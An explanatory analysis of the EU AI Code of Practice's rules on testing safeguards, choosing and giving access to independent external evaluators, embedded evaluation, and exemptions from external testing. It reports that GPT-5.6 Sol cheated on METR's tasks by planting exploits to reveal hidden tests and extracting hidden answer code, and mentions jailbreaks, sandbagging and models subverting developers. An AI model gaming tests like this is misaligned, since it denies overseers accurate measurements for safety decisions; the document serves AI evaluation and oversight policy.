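Once evaluators know what a model can do without safeguards, they need to find out how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision to proceed depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test that safeguard. For example, a company needs little evidence about its filters if it considers the model acceptable because it is too weak to help with weapons, but must test them thoroughly if the model is strong enough to help and only the filters make it acceptable.

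Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards. With safeguards, it refuses nearly all the requests and completes 2%. Specialists then spend two weeks looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards, and raise the figure to 45%. The 2% applies to a user who asks once and gives up, so the company cannot use it to show that the model is safe from a determined attacker. The Appendix requires tests that include determined attempts to get around the safeguards, including fine-tuning attacks if relevant.

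The company also has to consider whether anyone has already bypassed its safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. A jailbreak published a month after release can mean a good test result no longer holds. If the company offers the model for download, it must also expect users to remove the safeguards, so the test result without them may matter most.

### A scoring rule that decides the result

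METR ran into a problem with its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol that the Chapter does not address. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

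METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task prohibits. In one task, the model planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

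METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it avoided, and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

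If a company had set a risk tier at 50 hours, the same answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would have placed the model below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement, because the benchmark scores came from the developer and a trend is of little use for spotting the first model that departs from it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

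The Chapter mentions detailed inspection of transcripts as one way to show internal validity, and this can reveal that a model cheated. It does not specify how to score the attempt, and a single rule for all risks would probably be a mistake. In a test of cyber offence, breaking into the test environment demonstrates the skill being tested, so it arguably should count. In a test of AI research, stealing the answer does not demonstrate research ability. A company can at least choose its rule before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick the one that keeps a model below a tier. This would not have made METR's measurement usable, because METR already had a standard rule and the model cheated too often for it to work. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so an evaluator might change the result just by rewriting the instructions.

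### Manipulation and evidence from real use

Harmful manipulation is much harder to measure than hacking, where an attack either works or it doesn't. The Chapter singles out long conversations and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

A company could ask volunteers to read one paragraph by the model and say whether it changed their minds. This test would be easy to repeat, but the volunteers would know they were in a study and would see only one message. A better test would randomly assign people to long conversations with the model or with a neutral one, and measure their beliefs again a month later. Neither test covers the most serious form of the risk, a secret influence campaign on a whole electorate, because running one as an experiment would be unethical.

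Companies can get some of the missing evidence after release. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered post-market monitoring. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about how models are used and behave in the real world could complement evaluations done before release.

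That discussion covered all general-purpose models, but the approach is particularly well suited to detecting manipulation. A provider might find hundreds of accounts using its model to write to voters under false names, which no laboratory test would show. However, the records show what people attempted, not whether it changed anyone's vote. The provider also cannot see how people use downloaded copies of the model on their own computers, and any evidence appears only after the model is on the market.

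### Can anyone check "state of the art"?

The requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations is hard to apply to a risk like manipulation. These evaluations must go beyond best practice, but it is unclear what best practice is if providers have not agreed on a method.

Paskov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no standards existed for the quality of these evaluations. In October 2026, digital and technology ministers from the G7 countries agreed only to "consider introducing" common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, have gone further by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which they agree to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes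 that Google and Meta have not signed it, and that it is not yet clear how it will be enforced.

The AI Office can still check a good deal without an agreed test. It can ask whether evaluators fine-tuned the model, whether they gave it the same tools customers get, and how many tasks they used. Under Measure 10.1, companies must be able to justify their choice of a state-of-the-art method if the Office asks. The Office also receives results from several companies and can compare them. If four of them fine-tune their models before testing for biological risks and a fifth does not, the Office can ask the fifth to explain why. The Office also has some practical experience, as one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents for a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing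 exercise* (2025).

The Office can use the requirement to identify a company whose tests have fallen behind the field, but it cannot easily fault a test for a weakness that every company's test shares. If no company's test can reliably detect sandbagging, a company that uses the best available method complies with the Chapter, even though its result may be wrong.

The case for leaving the standard open is still strong. Paskov and colleagues argue that rigid standards could hold back a young field and might even do harm, since models gain new abilities and benchmark questions leak into training data. METR's result supports them. If the Code had required every company in 2025 to report a METR time horizon, a year later OpenAI would have had to submit a number that METR itself did not trust. A fixed test also gives companies a target to train for. The Chapter's recitals already allow some flexibility,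 accepting a method simpler than the most advanced one if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A company therefore need not run a costly uplift study for a model that plainly cannot do basic chemistry.

Paskov and colleagues wanted a body of vetted independent researchers, within the institutions the AI Act created, to keep the standards up to date. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which consists of the companies that have to meet the standards. These companies know how the tests work in practice, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements light.

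Some rules for running and reporting evaluations would outlast any particular test. Companies could commit to stating their scoring rule, number of tasks and elicitation methods before they run an evaluation, and to publishing a confidence interval with every score. These commitments would not have given METR a reliable number for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would make it harder for a company in the same position to report only the most convenient of three numbers.

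## Choosing independent external evaluators and agreeing their access

A company testing its own model has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, however careful it is. Appendix 3.5 of the Chapter therefore requires a Signatory to ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators also test the model, to the same standard as its own staff. The Signatory can skip this only if the model is close enough to one already treated as safe, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

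The duty applies to each systemic risk, so a company that hires excellent virologists still needs someone to test for cyberattacks. Recent practice has often fallen short. The Future of Life Institute lists two outside evaluators for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models. Both tested for misalignment, which is relevant to loss of control but reveals little about the risks from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. OpenAI had nine outside organisations test GPT-5. Together they covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none was described as testing for manipulation of the public.

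### Qualification and security

Much like the company's own teams, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. The Appendix does not prohibit a virology department and a software-testing firm from meeting this requirement as one team.

The evaluator must also have appropriate information security and must agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. This is reasonable, since an evaluator may be handling an unreleased model that will explain how to attack a power grid. But it rules out some good scientists, such as a university group that may know more about pathogens than any testing company but lacks secure file storage. Few evaluators have both the expertise and the security, and most of those already work with the providers.

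The Chapter's rules on insider threats also require background checks for evaluators who might get access to a model's unreleased parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). An evaluator who only sends questions to the model over a network would normally not need a background check.

### What counts as independent

The Chapter's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition gives no percentages and lists no forbidden relationships, so it helps to try it on some cases.

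The definition prohibits dependence but does not mention payment. A testing firm with a yearly income of €10 million that charges a Signatory €300,000 should therefore qualify, because it could survive losing the client. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its outside evaluators for their time. The terms of payment still matter, because even a small bonus for finding no problems would give the provider influence over the conclusions.

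If the same firm earned €6 million of its €10 million from that Signatory, it would not qualify as independent, because losing the contract might close the firm and everyone writing the report would know that. The Chapter sets no threshold between 3% and 60%. Such dependence is likely to be common among young evaluators, because few companies build such models and one large contract can make up most of a new firm's income.

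A government institute such as UK AISI easily meets the requirements for financial and management independence. Its reliance on the provider for access to an unreleased model cannot reasonably count as operational dependence, because that would exclude every external evaluator.

The definition covers only dependence on the Signatory, so it leaves open the harder question of whether a government institute is neutral. For example, the developer Z.ai worked with an academy that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A ministry that wants its national companies to succeed may not be neutral, but it does not depend on them. An evaluator that belonged to the provider's main competitor would also pass this part of the test. Only the requirement for "suitable conflict of interest policies" might address either case.

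Evaluators that are also business partners of the developer pose another difficulty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company, and will fund the work directly. The two already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture is so large that it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic financially, and it may well satisfy the glossary. It would have trouble meeting a stricter condition in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. The letter, signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, says that evaluators inside a company should have no other significant commercial business with it. This is the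 better test because a business partner stands to lose money if its report frightens customers away, even if it would easily survive the loss.

Personal ties are even harder to police. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to set up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating her company's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up.

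Bak-Coleman uses the story to attack AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show that any real evaluator has skewed a result. AEF-1 isn't part of the Code, but a Signatory that needs a "suitable" policy on conflicts of interest may well adopt the one the evaluators have already written, along with any gaps in it.

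He also points out that an evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, and no such policy can remove that incentive. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluator and developer as a "lopsided power dynamic". Appendix 3.5 doesn't change this, because the Signatory picks the evaluators.

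A financially independent evaluator can also be denied the chance to reach its own conclusions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind let outside testers choose their methods, but the company's own experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports. Those ratings may have been fair, but the definition assumes that evaluators reach their own conclusions, and testers who hand over transcripts for someone else to judge do not.

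### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The AI Office has begun to work out how to judge such cases. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help the Office develop independence and qualification requirements for the evaluators that providers hire. The Office looked for people who had run high-quality evaluations or written influential work on AI governance. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part in an online workshop on 15 July.

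The AI Office proposed a system for scoring external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanies the Office's workshop report of 21 October, describes two groups of criteria, qualification and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to assess it, and they should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

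"Influence" is broader than the glossary's "dependence". A large consulting firm with a joint business group might not depend on a provider but could still be influenced by it. A web page can't amend the Code, but the wording suggests the Office may consider more than whether an evaluator could survive without the provider.

The participants generally received the proposal well but had questions and concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office answered at the workshop and in its written report, describing its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

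Scoring evaluators works better than passing or failing them, because an evaluator that gets 20% of its income from one provider is neither clearly independent nor clearly captured. But if the Office added the marks for different criteria together, a technically excellent evaluator that gets all its income from one client could outscore a competent one with no ties. A minimum mark for each criterion would prevent that.

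The scoring would not cover everyone who tests models under the AI Act. The Office left two groups out of the July discussion: its own scientific panel and the experts the Commission can appoint to run evaluations on its behalf.

### How far inside the model evaluators can look

Once a Signatory has chosen its evaluators, it owes them the same kinds of support that Appendix 3.4 requires for its own teams: adequate access, information, time and other resources. The list for access is technical. "As appropriate", it includes:

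- activations, the values inside the network while it processes a text
- gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would alter the result
- logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment
- the chain of thought
- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, often called "helpful-only" because its developer has not trained it to refuse requests

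The Chapter does not specify when each of these is appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the glossary's definition of "appropriate", under which a measure may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Matching standard in the Code |
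|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": ask questions and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | "White-box": full access to internals, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

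If a model gets a multiple-choice question about making a toxin wrong, an evaluator with black-box access sees only the wrong answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator might also see that the model gave the right answer a 45% probability, and so came close to choosing it. White-box access lets the evaluator train the model a little on similar questions and check whether it then answers correctly. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that nobody finds. More time and context can also reduce false alarms.

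The lowest level of access is probably of little use under Appendix 3.5. A minor update may not need external evaluation, because it may count as similarly safe. Where the duty does apply, external evaluators' tests need state-of-the-art elicitation, and an evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model lacks one of the main ways to achieve it. A helpful-only version partly compensates, since the evaluator no longer has to get past refusals, but it will not reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

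### The case against deep access

Companies have real security reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who studies the filters that block dangerous requests learns how to get around them, and attackers would benefit if the findings leaked. A dishonest evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Even an honest one who works for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, usually in the busy weeks before a launch.

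Other industries have found ways to let outsiders examine confidential material. A provider can let evaluators run white-box analyses through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the parameters. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the task requires and keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, also treat security as part of the design of remote evaluations, with safeguards for both the evaluators and the provider's data. Some more ambitious tools, such as cryptographic proofs that verify a claim about a model without revealing anything else, are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

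These measures are better at preventing theft than at limiting what evaluators remember. An evaluator who learns of a clever training method in a reading room can still remember it afterward. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may still outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often invite outside assessments that no law requires. That is a weak argument for deep access, because the access companies have volunteered is mostly shallow.

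Appendix 3.4 of the Chapter requires Signatories to consider the security risks of deeper access and to "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". A Signatory worried about leaks can therefore insist on background checks and a controlled interface. If it refuses all access to the model's internals, it should have to explain why no such measure would work.

### Information, time and computing power

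Appendix 3.4 also entitles evaluators to information, as appropriate for the risk and the method. This includes relevant training data, test sets, past results and the model's specifications, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). If an evaluator measures 30% on a set of hacking tasks and learns that the company's own team measured 55%, the evaluator can infer that the company probably had better tools. Evaluators can use the training data to check whether the model had already seen their questions.

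The Chapter gives 20 business days or more as an example of a suitable evaluation period in most cases, not as a minimum. This period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors, running the tests and analysing the results.

The hypothetical company described earlier, which plans to launch on Monday 7 June 2027, could have its evaluators start on 3 May and get their results on 28 May. That leaves one week to read the findings and decide whether to go ahead. The model must also be almost finished by the start of May. If the company keeps training it during the month, the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one it releases. One remedy is to give them both an early version and the final candidate, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

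Evaluators need enough computing power to finish their tests in the twenty days, so Appendix 3.4 requires adequate computing budgets that allow long, parallel and repeated runs. Suppose the evaluators have 400 hacking tasks, run each one ten times and need an hour per run. Running around the clock, the 4,000 runs take a little over eight days if the company allows 20 at once, but about 33 days if it allows only five. Even if the slower runs began on 3 May, they would end on 5 June, two days before the launch, leaving almost no time to analyse the results.

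Evaluators should also get engineering support, because a software bug or an unexpected refusal can be mistaken for a lack of ability in the model. A Signatory may rely on an external evaluator's own statement that it has enough staff.

### Keeping the tests out of the provider's hands

Under Appendix 3.5, a Signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A provider that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, and the next score would then measure memorisation. It could also fix the model's responses to the few prompts that caused trouble without removing the dangerous ability.

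The rule weakens security because it restricts the obvious way to catch an evaluator misusing a helpful-only model, which is to read the evaluator's queries. A provider can still record who connected, when, and how much computing power they used. If the provider considers those records insufficient, it can ask the evaluator for permission to keep more, and an evaluator who refuses may get a more restricted version of the model.

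Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor retain the inputs and outputs of external tests, and Anthropic also describes settings that prevent storage. OpenAI offered the same to GPT-5's evaluators "upon request, if technically feasible". The Chapter instead requires providers to get evaluators' permission before keeping test inputs or outputs, so evaluators should not have to ask for their tests to stay private.

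### What evaluators actually got

The most detailed comparison covers models from 2025, so it shows practice at about the time the Code appeared. The figures come from the Future of Life Institute, except the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Model | Access before release | Version of the model | Publishing the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week | Pre-release snapshots | After company review, with possible redactions |
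| GPT-5 | Two to three weeks at most | Up to helpful-only | Needs approval for tests before release; free for independent tests of the released model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks at most | Safety filters switched off | Company staff wrote the reports |
| Grok 4 | More than five weeks at most | Up to helpful-only | After company review, with possible redactions |

Evaluators had less than twenty business days (four weeks) of access to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They may have had that long with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they clearly had longer only with Grok 4. But the Grok 4 figure is one of the hardest in the table to check, because xAI reported it in a survey and did not name its evaluators. Two of the other figures give only the longest period that any evaluator had, and other evaluators may have had much less.

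None of the four entries mentions access to activations or gradients. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, evaluators who can only query a helpful-only model still have black-box access. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 also finished after its own staff had begun using the model widely. The Chapter requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market, so external evaluators can finish after internal use begins and still meet the deadline, but their findings then come too late to protect anyone from problems that appear during that use.

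Practice had changed only partly by mid-2026. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought but still needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Appendix 3.5 does not prevent this, because it protects the integrity of the tests but gives evaluators no right to publish before release. Whether they can do so depends on their contract.

### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, a different provision with a confusingly similar number applies. Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, requires Signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

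- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, if there is one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards

The company can provide access over a network, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the model's parameters. Similarly safe or safer models are also exempt from the access requirement.

Under Appendix 3.5, a company chooses its evaluators and agrees terms with them privately. Measure 3.5 requires it to publish its criteria for assessing applications, so a research group unknown to the company can apply and know how it will be judged. The criteria may be stricter for access to the model version without safeguards. The company still writes the criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate, so no applicant is guaranteed a place, but a rejected applicant can cite the criteria if it disputes the decision.

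The rules on data are looser after release than before it. A Signatory may store and analyse evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it may not train models on their test runs without permission.

The Measure also protects evaluators from legal and technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that, at an October 2024 workshop, experts repeated the call for legal and technical "safe harbors" for people who test AI models in good faith. Software security already had such protections, along with bug bounties that pay people for finding flaws. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-organised the workshop, criticised the standard practice in AI, where companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

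The protection in Measure 3.5 applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission, misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, use their access for seriously dangerous activities or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must limit how long the company can delay publication, normally to 30 business days from when it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reports a jailbreak on Monday 3 May 2027, the company can usually delay publication until 14 June, not counting public holidays. The company may delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. A method for removing every safeguard from a model that anyone can download might justify a longer delay, because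 the company can't fix copies it no longer controls.

An outsider who tests a model after release therefore has stronger rights to publish than one who tests it before. This is partly reasonable, because findings about an unreleased model can reveal business plans. But it leaves the evaluators whose results matter most to the release decision most dependent on the company's goodwill.

### Evaluators inside the company

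In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, which goes well beyond a few weeks of testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, which the AI Office published on 27 November for a new workshop, uses the term "embedded evaluation" for this arrangement. Qualified independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

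The main benefit of embedding evaluators in a company is that they can study how a model came to behave as it does. A conventional evaluator might catch a model hiding a mistake, but an embedded one could also look at the training data that rewarded this behavior, search the company's internal records for other cases and ask the engineers whether they knew.

In a letter published six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum set out minimum conditions. Besides the rule on other business, it asked that no frontier AI company own or govern the evaluators, that no payment depend on their findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. The evaluators should also be open about their methods, findings, access and terms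 of work.

The companies did not accept all of this at once. Both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A day later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms.

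Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover.

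Most outside evaluators will not get those terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can still publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and then began reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. According to Reuters, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. That may be sensible caution early in a partnership, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company during the review.

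OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which must include the questions it couldn't assess.

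OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Its rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off its monitoring for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some check on employees' claims is fair because they can be mistaken, but readers would learn only that something was missing, not what the engineer had said.

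The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention that promise and presented the programme as fulfilling a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Its assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access can be generous, and the resources OpenAI lists include source code. The criticism is still fair, because an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to investigate, while an evaluator who receives only the material for an agreed question is much less likely to.

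Embedded evaluators could count towards the duty in Appendix 3.5, but only if they qualify as independent and test the model to the Chapter's standard for each risk. Apollo's four questions are about models that subvert their developers' intentions, so OpenAI would still need outside tests for biological weapons even with perfect answers to all four. METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, and companies can usually monitor their own equipment, so the ban on companies storing and analysing test runs would matter more for that team than for evaluators who use their own computers.

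Long stays can also make evaluators less independent, because people who share an office for months make friends and some get job offers. The AI Office's online workshop, planned for January 2027, may therefore discuss cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. The Office is also asking what embedded evaluators should see, how long they should stay, when a company may redact or delay their reports, and whether a regulator such as the Office should grade them. It will select workshop participants based on written proposals, and it cites Apollo's principles for embedded evaluation and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter as examples of what the proposals could cover.

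Giving evaluators better access will not fix problems with the tests themselves. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the experts behind the Code, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Even an evaluator on site at the company has to work out what a result in a test environment means for the outside world.

The workshop could still change what the Code requires in practice. The Office wants to learn the state of the art in embedded evaluation, and Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". If the Office decides that the state of the art for some risks includes evaluators embedded in the company, a Signatory that gives outside evaluators a week with a test interface will find it much harder to argue that this access is adequate.

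## Claiming an exemption from external evaluation

Under Appendix 3.5, a Signatory is exempt from external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model whose risk already counts as acceptable, or if the Signatory looked for evaluators early and still could not appoint any. The duty and both exemptions apply to each systemic risk separately. For example, a model that is no better at biology than its predecessor but much better at hacking would still need external cyber tests.

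The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the similarly-safe exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The Chapter requires less than proof. Under Appendix 2.2, a model "may be considered" similarly safe if it passes three tests, and the provider both runs the tests and decides whether the model qualifies.

### Finding a safe reference model

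The company first needs something to compare the new model with. Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a safe reference model:

- It was on the market before the Chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
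- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The reference model can be another company's. The Chapter assumes that a Signatory knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A Signatory that downloads a competitor's open model has the parameters but perhaps not the details of its training. Without those details, it would have to show in some other way that it knows enough about the model.

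The cut-off date allows models that nobody ever assessed under the Chapter to serve as references. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. All three meet the date condition. The condition had a practical purpose, since without it no model could have served as a reference on the day the Code came out. The drawback is that such a model can count as safe because of its release date and the absence of known problems. This matters less each year, since a new flagship model will outscore everything from early 2025, but a company can still use an old reference for a small, cheap model.

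An older model may also have been acceptable only because of its safeguards. METR notes in its template that Anthropic, as a precaution, treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly having reached the company's threshold for biological risk and added protections. A new model with the same biology scores but weaker filters would therefore not be similarly safe.

### Three benchmarks and two new models

The most concrete of the three tests in Appendix 2.2 compares benchmark scores. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which must be at least state-of-the-art. The company may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must run these benchmarks under Measure 3.2, with the same standards of rigour and elicitation as its other full evaluations.

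A hypothetical company wants to avoid external cyber evaluations for two new models. It removes the safeguards from both and from its reference model, then tests each of the three models on three sets of 400 tasks.

| Benchmark | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| Writing working exploits | 48% | 40% | 41% |
| Attacking a simulated network | 30% | 23% | 36% |

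Model A scores lower than the reference model on every benchmark and passes. Model B scores lower on two benchmarks and on average (44% against about 47%), but it fails because it scores six points higher on attacking a network. This strictness makes sense because a criminal would use the model for whatever it does best.

With 400 tasks, two equally able models would score within about 6.5 points of each other on the network benchmark in 95% of comparisons, so the company might object that B's lead is noise. But a margin of error that large is hardly "negligible". If it were, a company could qualify more easily by running smaller and less careful tests.

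Appendix 2.2 also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in what the company knows about the reference model, so greater uncertainty makes the exemption harder to claim. For the company to be 95% confident on any one of these benchmarks that Model A is not better at hacking than the reference model, Model A would need to score between five and six points lower. It scores seven or eight points lower, so it still passes.

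Always requiring a model to score six points below the reference model, though, would exclude even an exact copy of it. The drafters cannot have meant this, because they allowed equal scores. A company can narrow the margin by testing on more tasks. With 10,000 tasks it shrinks to little more than one point, and comparing the two models task by task usually reduces it further. For a small update, a precise record of what changed may be better evidence than any score.

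### Differences that scores miss

Model A must meet two more conditions. One is that the company must not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario for it. If the reference model only answered questions and Model A will operate customers' email accounts, a hacker could hijack Model A to send fraudulent messages from inside a business. That is a new scenario, so Model A would fail this condition despite its lower scores.

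There must also be no known difference between the models that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has risen. If the reference model was available only through the company's own servers, publishing Model A's parameters would probably count as such a difference, because users could strip out the safeguards. A new design whose reasoning people can no longer read would probably count too.

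The Chapter's glossary adds that "model" in these comparisons means a single version, so a company cannot combine the lowest scores from several versions of a new model. The glossary does not expressly require the version of the new model to match the version of the reference model. A company could compare a new model that refuses most hacking requests and completes 2% of hacking tasks with a helpful-only version of the reference model that completes 30%, and conclude that the new model is safer. The elicitation rules should prevent this. The company would do better to compare both models without safeguards and then consider the safeguards separately.

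### Ten releases that each gain half a point

Companies often update a model many times, so small differences can add up. For example, if outside evaluators test a model that completes 30% of the network tasks, and each of the next ten releases gains half a percentage point, the tenth will complete 35%.

If each of a company's releases scores half a percentage point higher than the one before, the difference on a 400-task test is two tasks, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The company would need about 65,000 tasks to detect it. If each release can serve as the reference for the next, the tenth would be exempt from external evaluation even though it scores five points higher than the last model that outsiders tested.

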